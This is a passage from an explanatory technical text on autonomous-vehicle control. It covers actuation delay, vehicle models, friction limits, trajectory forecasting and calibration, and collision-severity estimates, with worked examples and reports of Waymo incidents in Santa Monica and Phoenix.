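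The longest delay that still avoids contact is just under 0.25 s. Beyond that, the impact speed rises steeply, reaching 2.4 m/s at 0.3 s. If the planner assumes a delay of 0.2 s and the actual delay is 0.3 s, it predicts a safe stop, but the vehicle collides.

Delay accounts for a larger share of stopping distance at low speed. The distance travelled during a half-second delay is 48% of the stopping distance at 7.6 m/s but only 19% at 30 m/s. Rules for a safe following distance, which a later section covers, start from the same formula.

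### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car had just dropped off a passenger and was travelling empty at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The child got out of the last one, hurried between it and the large SUV in front, and crossed into the Waymo car's lane. The car braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

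The NTSB has not given a contact speed. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts it at under 6 mph and states that the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV. A copy of the company's crash report on the website Platform Aeronaut lists a speed of 6 mph without indicating when the car was travelling at that speed.

Waymo also cites its own peer-reviewed model, in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the car and the human both braked at 7 m/s², the car would have to start braking about 0.3 s sooner to hit the child at 6 mph instead, which is plausible for a computer. But The Robot Report, a trade publication, pointed out that outsiders could not easily check the comparison because Waymo had not released a video.

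The car's speed before the child appeared also mattered. The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 12 m beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. At constant deceleration, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from about 15.9 mph, because 17² − 6² = 253 ≈ 15.9². By Waymo's figures, a car travelling at 15 mph at the same spot, with the same delay and braking, would therefore have stopped before it reached her.

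The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into this kind of choice five days after the crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) states that the investigation will examine whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. It will also examine how the system is intended to behave in school zones, including its speed. By early December 2026, neither NHTSA nor the NTSB had published final findings, and the NTSB still described its account as preliminary.

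### Why delay makes a car weave

Delay also disturbs ordinary steering, because the controller corrects an error that the sensors measured some time ago. Suppose a car is 0.50 m to the left of its path, and its controller moves it back at 2 m/s for every metre of measured error. Without delay, the car's sideways movement slows as it nears the path, and it settles there. With a delay of 0.4 s, the car is 0.10 m from the path after 0.4 s but still moving right at 1 m/s, because the steering is responding to the old error of 0.50 m. After 0.8 s, it is 0.14 m to the right of the path and still moving away.

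The rule in this example is

dx/dt = −k x(t − T)

where x is the sideways error, T is the delay and k, the gain, sets how strongly the controller corrects. The product kT determines what happens. Up to about 0.37, the car returns without crossing the path. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it swings from side to side by smaller and smaller amounts, and above 1.57 the swings grow. The example has a kT of 0.8. With the same 0.4 s delay, the car would return smoothly only if the gain were below about 0.9, less than half its value in the example.

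*A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control* (Festl and Stolz, 2025) reports simulations of three steering controllers at 1 m/s, a speed at which tyre forces hardly matter. Adding 0.4 s of delay made the car weave around the path with all three, and it weaved more when a controller was tuned to reach the path faster. A designer can reduce weaving by choosing gentler steering or by having the car aim at a point farther ahead, but the car then takes longer to correct an error.

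### Steering from a predicted position

Another remedy is to calculate where the car will be when a new command takes effect. The software records the commands it has sent that the car has not yet carried out. It starts from the latest measured state, applies those commands in a vehicle model, and chooses the next command for the resulting position and heading. At 11.1 m/s with a delay of 0.4 s, the predicted position is 4.4 m beyond the measured one.

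Festl and Stolz treat the car's movement in each time step as a circular arc, so they can predict it with a short formula. The model's position drifts from the car's real position over a long drive, so they take only the movement during the delay from the model. They rotate this movement to match the car's measured heading and add it to the measured position.

The method was tested on a simulated car travelling at 11.1 m/s through a right-hand bend with a radius of 27 m, then a left-hand bend whose radius widened from 27 m to 100 m. The combined delay was about 0.4 s. Compensating for 0.4 s made the car follow the path far better than no compensation, though not as well as a car without delay. Compensating for only 0.2 s worked less well. Setting the model's wheelbase 10% too short increased the path error only slightly, but it made the steering oscillate at high speed.

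Werner and colleagues tested a real sports car in a much harder task, drifting, in which the rear tyres slide continuously while the car follows a curve. A drifting car spins unless the controller keeps correcting it, so even a short delay is dangerous. In an idealised simulation, the car's oscillations became catastrophic once the delay exceeded 95 ms. The real car's steering and engine both took longer than that to respond, and without prediction the car swung more and more widely until it spun.

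Werner and colleagues' predictor calculates the car's state 170 ms ahead in steps of 10 ms. They chose 170 ms by trial, and it lies between the 140 ms steering delay and the 280 ms engine delay. With the predictor and some extra braking to keep the speed down, the car drove figures of eight on a partly wet surface and stayed within 1.1 m of its path. In earlier work by other researchers, a purpose-built electric car whose motors responded almost instantly stayed within 1.4 m on slightly tighter circles. Werner and colleagues have not proved that their controller is stable, and they have tested it only on circles and figures of eight.

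The same idea helps when perception is slow. Wang and colleagues' system recalculates its commands 20 times a second even if new perception results arrive less often. Between results, it shifts the last planned route to allow for the distance the car has moved. In their simulations, cutting perception to five results a second hardly changed the driving score, whereas repeating the last command until the next result made the score collapse. The shift corrects only for the car's own movement, so if a pedestrian changes direction between results, the system still uses their position from the last one.

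Prediction cannot shorten the delay in responding to an unexpected event. If a child steps out from behind an SUV, the earlier commands do not account for her, so the car travels a distance vT before it begins to slow, where v is its speed and T is the delay.

### Two models of the same car

All these predictions need equations for how the car responds to a command. The two most common vehicle models simplify the car to a bicycle, with one wheel at the front and one at the back.

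The kinematic bicycle model assumes that each wheel moves exactly where it points:

dx/dt = v cos ψ

dy/dt = v sin ψ

dψ/dt = (v/L) tan δ

The position of the rear axle is given by x and y, ψ is the heading, v is the speed, L is the wheelbase and δ is the steering angle. The equations do not include mass, tyres or road surface.

Real tyres slip slightly sideways in a bend, and this slip produces the force that turns the car. The dynamic bicycle model includes these forces:

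m(dv_y/dt + v_x r) = F_f cos δ + F_r

I dr/dt = l_f F_f cos δ − l_r F_r

The forward and sideways speeds are v_x and v_y, and r is the rate at which the heading changes. The car has mass m and rotational inertia I. F_f and F_r are the sideways forces on the front and rear tyres, at distances l_f and l_r from the centre of mass. For each tyre, Wang and colleagues use the force

F = μN tanh(Cα/(μN))

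where α is the slip angle between the wheel's direction and its actual movement, C is the tyre's stiffness, N is the weight on the tyre and μ is the coefficient of friction. At small slip angles the force is close to Cα. At large ones it levels off at μN, and turning the wheel further adds no more force.

The kinematic model ignores tyre slip, and even a small slip angle can take a car noticeably off its planned path. For a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m, the model gives a steering angle of 0.056 radians (3.2°) for a bend with a radius of 50 m. If the front tyres slip by 0.01 radians more than the rear ones, the car follows a radius of 61 m instead. After 20 m, it is about 0.7 m outside the planned path.

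The kinematic model is safer at very low speed. The slip angle depends on the sideways speed divided by the forward speed, so the dynamic equations become unreliable as the car comes to a stop. Many systems therefore use both models. Wang and colleagues blend from the kinematic to the dynamic model between 1 and 3 m/s, while Raji and colleagues use the kinematic model up to 8 m/s and then change gradually to the dynamic one.

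Even a detailed dynamic model can be less accurate during brief events. Wang and colleagues used theirs to forecast their simulated car's position one second ahead. The error was 0.06 m in uneventful driving, but 0.59 m during low-speed braking, 0.41 m during gear changes and 0.22 m in hard cornering. A planner that allows only for the average error would leave too little margin when the car brakes to a stop behind another vehicle.

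### The friction limit

No vehicle model, however accurate, lets a car exceed the grip of its tyres. On a level road, and ignoring aerodynamic forces, the limit is

a_x² + a_y² ≤ (μg)²

where a_x is the acceleration or braking along the road, a_y is the sideways acceleration and g is 9.8 m/s². Driving round a bend of radius R requires a sideways acceleration of v²/R.

A plan to take a bend of 50 m radius at 15 m/s requires a lateral acceleration of 15²/50 = 4.5 m/s². This is feasible on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, which allows 7.8 m/s². A slippery road with a coefficient of 0.4 allows only 3.9 m/s², so no controller can make the car follow the plan. The tightest curve the car can drive at that speed has a radius of 57 m, so after 30 m it is more than a metre outside the planned path. To stay on the path, it has to slow to 14 m/s before the bend.

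Braking and cornering share the same grip. At 13 m/s on the slippery road, the bend uses 3.4 m/s² and leaves only 2.0 m/s² for braking, about half of what the car would have on a straight. Low friction can matter more than delay. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the car travelling at 7.6 m/s when a person appeared 6 m ahead needs 7.4 m to stop even with no delay, so it hits the person at about 3.3 m/s.

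Planners such as those of Raji and colleagues include this limit as a constraint, so they reject bends that the tyres cannot manage. But the constraint needs a value for friction, and the planner has to set the speed before the car reaches the bend. Wang and colleagues found that measurements of speed and turning rate reveal friction only briefly, when the tyres are close to their limit. Their system estimates other differences between the car and its model while driving, such as a steering offset, but it does not estimate friction and could not compensate for changes in it. Werner and colleagues also list friction estimation as a remaining limitation of their controller.

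### How closely cars follow their plans

Tracking error is the distance between the car's planned and actual positions. It is the combined effect of delay, model errors and limited grip that remains after the controller's corrections.

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared their model car with a simulated copy in experiments that show how much feedback can correct. First they sent identical recorded commands to both. The real car travelled 2.87 m, and the simulated car's distance differed by 0.87 m. In left turns, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 m, and the simulated car's was 0.81 m smaller. In right turns, the radii differed by only 0.16 m. The real car steered asymmetrically, and the researchers suspect that the simulation was calibrated on right turns.

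Each car then steered towards a series of points, using its own measured position. The two paths now differed by an average of 0.07 to 0.13 m on most routes and 0.38 m on sharp turns. The model still differed from the car, but the controller removed much of the resulting error before it could build up.

Perception errors, not the remaining differences, caused the model car's crashes. On a course with obstacles in and just after a bend, its modular driving system failed in four of eight real runs and in none of eight simulated ones. When the planner received the true positions of the obstacles, the system succeeded in all eight runs in both settings. The car moved at well under 1 m/s and hardly tested its tyres, so the result does not show that vehicle response is a minor problem at high speed or on an icy road.

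Raji and colleagues' autonomous race car lapped the Yas Marina circuit in Abu Dhabi in 58.76 s, and a former Formula 1 driver took 57.57 s in the same car. Under autonomous control, the car stayed within 0.40 m of the planned path except in one bend, where the error reached about 0.6 m. The controller's model assumed a flat road, so it did not account for a bump there that pressed the car harder onto the road and changed the sideways force on its tyres.

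Only part of the difference between the planned and actual drive was a fault. The turbocharged engine delivered its power late out of one corner, and the controller's model did not include this delay. On the straights, the car fell short of the planned speed because the team had deliberately overstated the engine's performance, and this shortfall kept the controller at full throttle.

Reducing tracking error can be the wrong priority. On one occasion, the race car entered a corner slightly too fast, its rear tyres began to slide, and it pointed up to 13° away from its direction of travel. The controller temporarily gave less weight to following the path and more to stability. In one prediction the researchers examined, this raised the expected path error from 0.74 to 0.94 m but produced much stronger countersteering. In the real event, the car was stable again about 20 m after the slide peaked.

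Tracking error also depends on how often the plan changes. If a planner starts each new plan from the car's measured position, the recorded error resets to zero every cycle, even while the car drifts from its original route. Raji and colleagues avoid this by starting each plan from the previous one. They restart from the measured position only when the error passes a threshold or the objective changes.

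### Learned vehicle models

A more accurate vehicle model should improve control, and several groups now train neural networks to provide one. In *CAPE*, Ali, Arrafi and colleagues (2026) compared three such models with five controllers in a 1:43-scale racing simulation. Each model keeps the bicycle equations and uses a network to estimate quantities such as tyre stiffness from recent driving. The tests added sensor noise, crosswind, a 20 ms steering delay and errors in the car's mass and grip.

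The model that predicted forward speed best did not give the best driving. Its typical speed error was about a quarter smaller than that of the researchers' model, but its error in turning rate was 24 times as large. With an optimising controller that updated its model during the lap, the researchers' model averaged 5.82 s per lap and the better speed predictor averaged 8.80 s, counting each failed lap as 15 s. Bicycle models with fixed parameters did worse than the researchers' model with every controller. The error in turning rate may explain part of the result, because such an error changes the car's heading and so moves it farther off line with every metre.

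The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because each learned model also simulated the car in its own tests. A model may have scored well because its simulated car was easier to drive, rather than because it described a real car more accurately. Tracking error can also be misleading by itself. With a simple feedback controller, one model had less than half the lengthwise error of the researchers' model, but its lap took 16.3 s, compared with 6.4 s for the researchers' model.

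### Training with the controller in the loop

Most end-to-end driving networks learn to produce a plan, which a separate hand-tuned controller must then follow. Training stops at the plan, so the network never learns which plans the car can carry out smoothly. Wang and colleagues include a vehicle model in training. Their network outputs throttle, brake and steering commands, and the model calculates the motion these would produce over the next two seconds. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the difference between this motion and an expert driver's. The vehicle equations are differentiable, so the software can calculate how a small change in each command would alter the motion.

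The system achieved a driving score of 86.7 out of 100 on 220 routes in the CARLA driving simulator. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The same planner with a conventional controller scored 83.8. The difference in comfort was larger, with 47% less jerk and 64% fewer switches in and out of braking.

On 52 difficult routes, a version trained to copy the expert's commands instead of the resulting motion matched the expert's steering commands more closely than the full system did, but its driving score was 62.0, against 69.3 for the full system. The recordings contain only four commands a second, too few to reproduce the expert's motion. A version with a simple kinematic model scored 68.6, almost the same as the full system, but its jerk was 50% higher. In these tests, a detailed vehicle model mainly made the driving smoother.

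The trained controller also exposed errors in the vehicle model. Wang and colleagues had first fitted the model to test manoeuvres with abrupt, constant inputs, but the controller used moderate, smoothly changing inputs that those tests had barely covered. For these inputs, the model predicted speeds that were too high. It underestimated the pauses during gear changes and overestimated the time the brakes took to release. Correcting 12 numbers in the model removed most of the speed error and cut the estimated brake lag from 150 to 50 ms. A delay measured in one style of driving may therefore be wrong for another.

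One simulation study changed the car without retraining the controller's neural network. When a steering offset was added, software that compared predicted with measured motion identified it within 0.25 s in one test, and the controller corrected for it. Controllers without this estimate left the lane and hit roadside objects. An added actuator delay was harder to handle because training had not included one. The trained controller remained stable, while a conventional controller with the same offset correction became much less accurate and much jerkier.

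On empty roads, where the planned route was clean, the controller that optimised its commands over a two-second horizon got the highest driving score in most of these conditions. On the full set of 220 routes with traffic, it scored 79.6, the lowest of the systems tested. The learned planner's routes were noisy at their far end, and this controller tried to follow them to the end.

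## Uncertainty about other road users and about how bad a collision would be

A car that measures its surroundings perfectly and follows its trajectory exactly can still hit someone who moves in a way the planner did not predict. The planner needs a forecast of the next few seconds, but the people around the car may not have decided what to do yet, and they may change their minds because of what the car does.

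### From tracks and a map to several possible paths

A prediction module uses a map and each road user's recent track to produce several possible future paths, with a probability for each. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) describes a module developed partly at Waymo. Its inputs include each vehicle's recent positions, speeds and headings, sampled five times a second, and whether the vehicle is signalling or parked. They also include 500 points that mark the nearby lanes. A neural network uses these inputs to predict paths for the next 15 seconds. Its training data came from 19 million scenes, equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving.

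The network gives each path k a score f_k, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

π_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

For instance, if a cyclist has two possible paths with scores of 2.2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. The network also estimates how far the cyclist might stray from each path at each moment. Together these give the probability density of a whole future trajectory s:

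p(s) = Σ_k π_k Π_t N(s_t; μ_k,t, Σ_k,t)

Here μ_k,t is the position on path k at time t, and N is a normal distribution centred on that position with spread Σ_k,t. The π_k describe uncertainty about what the cyclist intends, and the spreads describe uncertainty about how the cyclist will do it. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) calls this format, a Gaussian mixture, a de facto standard. Some modules start with 64 paths for each road user, and Tolstaya and colleagues' module has 287. Planners rarely have time to check that many, so other software first reduces them to a few. If this software drops an unlikely but dangerous path, the planner cannot allow for it.

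Learning the probabilities is difficult because a recording shows only one outcome. If a cyclist could have gone left or right and went left, the recording doesn't show how likely the cyclist was to go right. Tolstaya and colleagues' training method finds the predicted path that ends closest to the real one, moves it closer and raises its probability. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on single outcomes commonly produces several nearly identical paths and an unreliable ranking of paths by probability.

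### Three ways to use the paths

Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist, who will ride straight on with probability 0.9 and cut in with probability 0.1. If the cyclist cuts in while the car is passing, they collide, which carries a penalty of 100. Slowing down avoids any collision but carries a penalty of 2.

| Planning rule | Cost of passing | Cost of slowing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest path | 0 | 2 | Pass |
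| Probability-weighted average | 10 | 2 | Slow |
| Worst case | 100 | 2 | Slow |

A planner that uses only the most likely path computes a planned cost of 0, but its realised cost averages 10 over many such encounters. The gap is positive on average even though the forecast was exactly right, because the planner used only part of the forecast.

The other two rules disagree when a cut-in is less likely. With a probability of 0.01, the average cost of passing is only 1, so a planner that uses the average passes. A worst-case planner still slows, as it would for any cut-in in the forecast, however unlikely. A later section compares these rules.

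Averaging the costs of the cyclist's possible paths can give a different result from calculating the cost of the average path. If the cyclist will be 1.5 m to the side of the car's path with probability 0.9 and directly in it with probability 0.1, the average position is 1.35 m to the side. A planner that checked only this position might find enough room to pass, although the cyclist would never be there.

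### Forecasts that ignore the car's plan

The simplest approach is to forecast how other road users will move and then plan around the forecasts. This works on an open road, but when the surroundings are complex enough, as they can be in a crowd, the planner judges every way forward to be unsafe, and the robot or car stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

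Uncertainty seems to explain the problem. If each of n pedestrians independently has a 1% chance of stepping into the car's path, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With the costs from the cyclist example, the car should proceed past two pedestrians, at an expected cost of 1.99, but stop for three, at 2.97. The car would therefore wait for nearly any crowd to disperse.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone else's path exactly, because its planner has no model of cooperation. For example, a robot may need a 1 m gap to get through a line of people walking 0.8 m apart. An accurate forecast of how they would walk if the robot stayed still would contain no gap wide enough, but someone would probably make room if the robot edged forward.

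*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues) tested this idea in 488 runs of a real robot among pedestrians. At densities near one person per square metre, a planner that modelled people and the robot as cooperating to avoid each other performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. These results support modelling cooperation, but misjudging a small robot is much less dangerous for a pedestrian than misjudging a car.

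### Forecasts that depend on the car's plan

A conditional forecast predicts what another driver will do if the car follows a particular trajectory. The forecasting module takes that candidate trajectory as an extra input, so its output can change with the candidate. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which one simulated vehicle was forced to brake steadily for five seconds while a learned driver model controlled the others. Most of the other vehicles' forecasts barely changed, because the model had learned that the braking vehicle did not influence them.

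Tolstaya and colleagues measure influence by comparing the two kinds of forecast. If a is the car's plan and b is a possible response by another driver, the influence of the plan is

D = Σ_b p(b | a) log [p(b | a) / p(b)]

Suppose a driver in the next lane would give way with probability 0.5 if the car's plan were unknown and 0.9 if the car began to merge. Then D is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the plan made no difference, D would be zero. Averaging D over the car's possible plans shows which road users are most likely to interact with the car, so a system with limited computing time can forecast those users first.

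In a test on more than 8 million pairs of vehicles, giving the module one vehicle's actual future motion reduced its average error for the other by 10%, from 3.49 to 3.14 m. This average weights the error of each predicted path by its probability. The error of the best path fell by only 3%, so the extra information mainly improved the probabilities. The benefit to a planner may be smaller, because a planner needs to predict only the effects of its own vehicle's actions. If two drivers both brake for a red light, knowing that one braked helps to forecast the other, even though neither influenced the other.

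Conditional forecasts can also make a car drive too aggressively. A planner that expects others to react may pull out in front of anyone, because the forecast shows them braking in time. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) describes this fault and the opposite one in a left turn across oncoming traffic. The car waits too long outside the junction if its forecasts ignore its own plan, and turns too aggressively if its planner in effect assumes that it controls the other driver. The better plan is to enter the junction, then turn or wait depending on whether the other driver yields. A later section covers plans that keep two options open in this way.

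*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of connecting the same basic predictor and planner, using the nuPlan simulator. In the proposed version, the planner generates many candidate trajectories and groups similar ones. For each group, the predictor generates several possible responses from other drivers, step by step, and updates their probabilities as the predicted encounter unfolds. The planner then averages the cost over these responses. Candidates that would quickly reveal another driver's intentions tend to score well, because they leave less uncertainty about a collision.

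| How the forecasts treat the car's plan | Successful merges into next lane | Collisions when joining from a ramp | Deadlocks in left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 37.5% | 10% | 15% |
| Use only the previous plan | 56.25% | 25% | 10% |
| Use each candidate, with one likeliest response | 62.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Use each candidate, with fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 15% | 30% |
| Use each candidate, with updated probabilities | 75% | 0% | 5% |

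On the ramp, the car that ignored its own influence on the approaching driver was slow and still crashed in 10% of runs. The three simpler kinds of conditional forecast made crashes more frequent because they overestimated how readily that driver would yield. Conditioning therefore helped the car merge but did not by itself make it safer.

The evidence for the full method is encouraging but limited. Each collision rate comes from only 20 runs, and a method with a true collision rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a crash. The other drivers were simulated, and a formula set how cooperative each one was. Real drivers may respond differently to a car that edges into their lane, particularly once they learn that it will back down.

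### Whether better forecasts give better driving

Researchers usually grade predictors on recorded drives, by the average distance between the predicted path and the real one. If a predictor outputs six paths, a common measure counts only the one closest to the real path. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, tested whether a lower error on this measure leads to better driving. They selected 50 scenes from nuPlan in which the car had to interact with another road user, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. They combined several predictors with two planners, one that used only the most likely path and one that prepared for several.

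The table shows some of their results. The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and the error is the average for the best of six paths during the simulated drives. MTR, Wayformer and Autobot are neural networks, and MTR-Mini is a version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters.

| Predictor | Error | Likeliest-path planner: score, collisions | Multi-path planner: score, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 0.746, 12% | 0.881, 2% |
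| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 0.654, 14% | 0.837, 6% |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 0.697, 12% | 0.818, 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 0.697, 16% | 0.850, 2% |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 0.585, 14% | 0.790, 8% |

Changing the planner made more difference than changing the predictor. Every predictor in the table gave better results with the multi-path planner, and even Autobot with that planner outscored perfect forecasts with the other planner. Among the neural networks, the most accurate predictor did not lead to the best driving. The differences in collision rate are weak evidence, however, because a single collision in 50 scenes is 2%.

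With perfect forecasts, the likeliest-path planner still crashed in 12% of the scenes. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the forecasts could not have been wrong. The crashes must have come from how the car planned or carried out its own motion.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, found a similar pattern in planners that closely combine forecasting with planning. On 1,118 mostly ordinary scenes with traffic that reacted to the car, a planner called DIPP scored 77.7 out of 100 with its usual forecasts, 79.0 with perfect forecasts and 56.9 with none. On 80 difficult scenes, another planner, DTPP, scored 37.3 with its usual forecasts, 25.1 with perfect forecasts and 21.7 with none. Perfect forecasts reduced DTPP's collisions but lowered its overall score.

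Forecasts therefore matter, but these planners could not make good use of better ones. Distelzweig and colleagues suspect that the planners had too few good manoeuvres to choose from. A forecast that the next lane will be clear does not help a planner that considers only its own lane. When the researchers added trajectories in other lanes to PDM-Closed, the simple planner described in the first section, its score on the difficult scenes rose from 41.9 to 63.7, even though it still forecast that all other road users would keep a constant velocity.

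In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) found that the car tended to drive slightly worse in scenes where forecasts were more accurate. Across 9,059 scenes, the correlation between forecast accuracy and overall driving performance was between −0.34 and −0.40 for three predictors. Each correlation compares different scenes with the same predictor, so the result does not show that switching to a more accurate predictor would make driving worse. A traffic jam, for instance, may be easy to forecast and slow to drive through.

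An earlier study, *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), offers a better explanation for the weak link between a predictor's accuracy and driving performance. When a car drives differently from the one in the recording, the traffic around it also changes, so the predictor's error on the new drive may differ from its error on the recording. The study attributes 77% of the mismatch to this effect for one planner and 70% for another. Accuracy measured during the car's own simulated drives was a much better guide to how well it drove. Developers should therefore test a predictor together with the planner that will use it, in traffic that responds to the car.

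### Whether the stated probabilities are right

A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. About one in ten of the cyclists it gives a 10% chance of cutting in should do so. In the cyclist example, the car should pass only if the chance is below 2%. If the module outputs 1% when the true figure is 10%, the planner computes a cost of 1 for passing, but the average realised cost is 10.

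The usual accuracy measure cannot reveal such an error. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced a large public dataset from Waymo, points out that a score for the best of several predicted paths improves as a module adds paths, whatever probabilities it gives them. The paper proposes a measure that also penalises false paths that were given high probabilities.

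Several studies have found the probabilities unreliable. *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* (2021) reports overconfident forecasts for pedestrians at all three time horizons examined, from 0.44 to 2.52 seconds. The problem was worst at the shortest horizon, which matters most for emergency braking. Training the network on slightly blurred positions corrected it. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), current systems often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in new, complex or interactive ones. A car using such a system would be too cautious in familiar scenes and not cautious enough in more difficult ones.

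More recent work suggests that calibration is worth improving. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), researchers trained predictors to estimate their uncertainty more accurately and tested them with a planner on recorded pedestrian scenes. Large improvements in calibration helped the planner reach its goal more often, though by somewhat longer routes, while small improvements made no noticeable difference. *Heteroscedastic Diffusion for Multi-Agent Trajectory Modeling* (2026) notes that researchers have done relatively little work on estimating a probability for each path.

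Checking small probabilities also takes a lot of driving. If 2% of cyclists cut in, there is a 13% chance that a car will pass 100 of them without any cutting in. The developer also needs enough encounters of each kind, because a module can be right on average while overestimating the risk from adults and underestimating it from children.

### Two collisions with the same towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a backward-facing pickup truck straight along a central turn lane. The pickup was at an angle, partly in the traffic lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

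Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the company's software incorrectly predicted the motion of a towed pickup because the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo submitted, adds that the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned, so it did not follow directly behind the truck. Neither document gives the predicted path, but an invented example shows how such an error could arise. If software forecasts that every vehicle will move along its own length, and a pickup travels at 10 m/s while angled 15° from its direction of travel, the forecast position will be 2.6 m too far to one side after one second, which could be enough to make an occupied lane look free.

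New measurements did not prevent either collision. A misinterpreted angle can affect every new forecast, as a constant sensor bias can. More predicted paths would have helped the planner only if one had been close to the pickup's real path. The second collision shows that cars with the same software can share the same fault, so their errors are not independent. Waymo began installing a correction nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

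The cause of another recall is less clear. In August 2026, Avride recalled the software in 223 test vehicles because it could steer a car into an adjacent lane without leaving enough room for a vehicle there. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) gives the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", which could mean a wrong forecast, a wrong position estimate or a poor choice by the planner.

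### How bad a collision would be

The cyclist example gives every collision a cost of 100, but a scraped bumper and a death are very different outcomes. An objective can instead use

expected harm = probability of collision × average harm if a collision occurs

To estimate how bad a collision would be, the planner first predicts the impact, including its speed and angle and who or what the car would hit. It then uses data from past crashes to estimate how often similar impacts cause serious injury.

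For people inside vehicles, a common measure of the impact is delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the crash. If two vehicles with masses m₁ and m₂ lock together, the first one's delta-v is

Δv₁ = m₂/(m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos θ)

where v₁ and v₂ are their speeds and θ is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one vehicle relative to the other.

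| Collision between two cars of equal mass | Relative speed | Delta-v of each car |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at 50 and 45 km/h | 5 km/h | 2.5 km/h |
| At right angles, both at 50 km/h | 71 km/h | 35 km/h |
| Head-on, both at 50 km/h | 100 km/h | 50 km/h |

The angle can therefore matter more than the car's own speed. In both collisions with the towed pickup, the vehicles were moving in the same direction at low relative speeds, which helps to explain why nobody was hurt. Mass matters too, since the car's delta-v in a head-on collision would rise from 50 to 67 km/h if the other vehicle were twice as heavy. Where the car is hit also matters, because a door protects the occupants less than the bonnet does.

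A pedestrian or cyclist weighs so little compared with a car that a full impact changes the person's velocity by almost the car's whole speed. The person also has no protective structure around them and may then hit the ground. Injury estimates for pedestrians therefore usually start from the car's impact speed, often with a logistic curve:

P(serious injury) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(v − m)))

At speed m, half of the people hit suffer a serious injury, and b sets how steeply the risk rises with speed. With invented values of 50 km/h for m and 0.1 for b, the risk is 5% at 20 km/h, 12% at 30 km/h and 27% at 40 km/h.

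The curve is uncertain, which can change these figures a great deal. If m is between 40 and 60 km/h, the risk at 40 km/h is between 12% and 50%. The impact speed is also uncertain, because it depends on when the person appears and how hard the car can brake. If speeds of 20 and 40 km/h are equally likely, the average risk is 16%, but a planner that uses only the average speed of 30 km/h will estimate 12%.

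The crash records behind such curves are also biased. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians are hit at a certain speed and 50 are seriously injured. If the police record every serious injury but only half of the other cases, the risk calculated from the records will be 9.5% instead of 5%. Investigators also often have to estimate the impact speed afterwards. And a single curve does not show the large differences between people, such as the greater danger of the same impact to an 80-year-old than to a 30-year-old.

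Driverless fleets have had too few injuries to establish how often their crashes injure someone. When NHTSA opened its investigation of Avride in May 2026, it listed 16 crashes and one alleged minor injury. Even if those crashes were typical, the true share of crashes that cause an injury could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 30%.

A rough severity estimate can still improve a plan. If an objective assigns the same penalty to every collision, braking does not improve a plan's score when a collision is unavoidable. Uber's software in Tempe, which slowed only gradually in that situation, had a similar fault. In Santa Monica, hitting the child at 14 mph instead of 6 mph would have involved more than five times the kinetic energy, but a fixed collision penalty would be the same for both impacts.

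Sometimes the exact severity of a collision does not affect the choice. If there is a 10% chance that a cyclist cuts in and the penalty for slowing is 2, the car should slow if the penalty for a collision is more than 20. Any estimate from 50 to 500 leads to the same choice. If the chance is 1%, the threshold is 200, and a range of 50 to 500 is too wide to determine whether the car should slow or pass.

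## How selecting and repeating plans enlarges small errors

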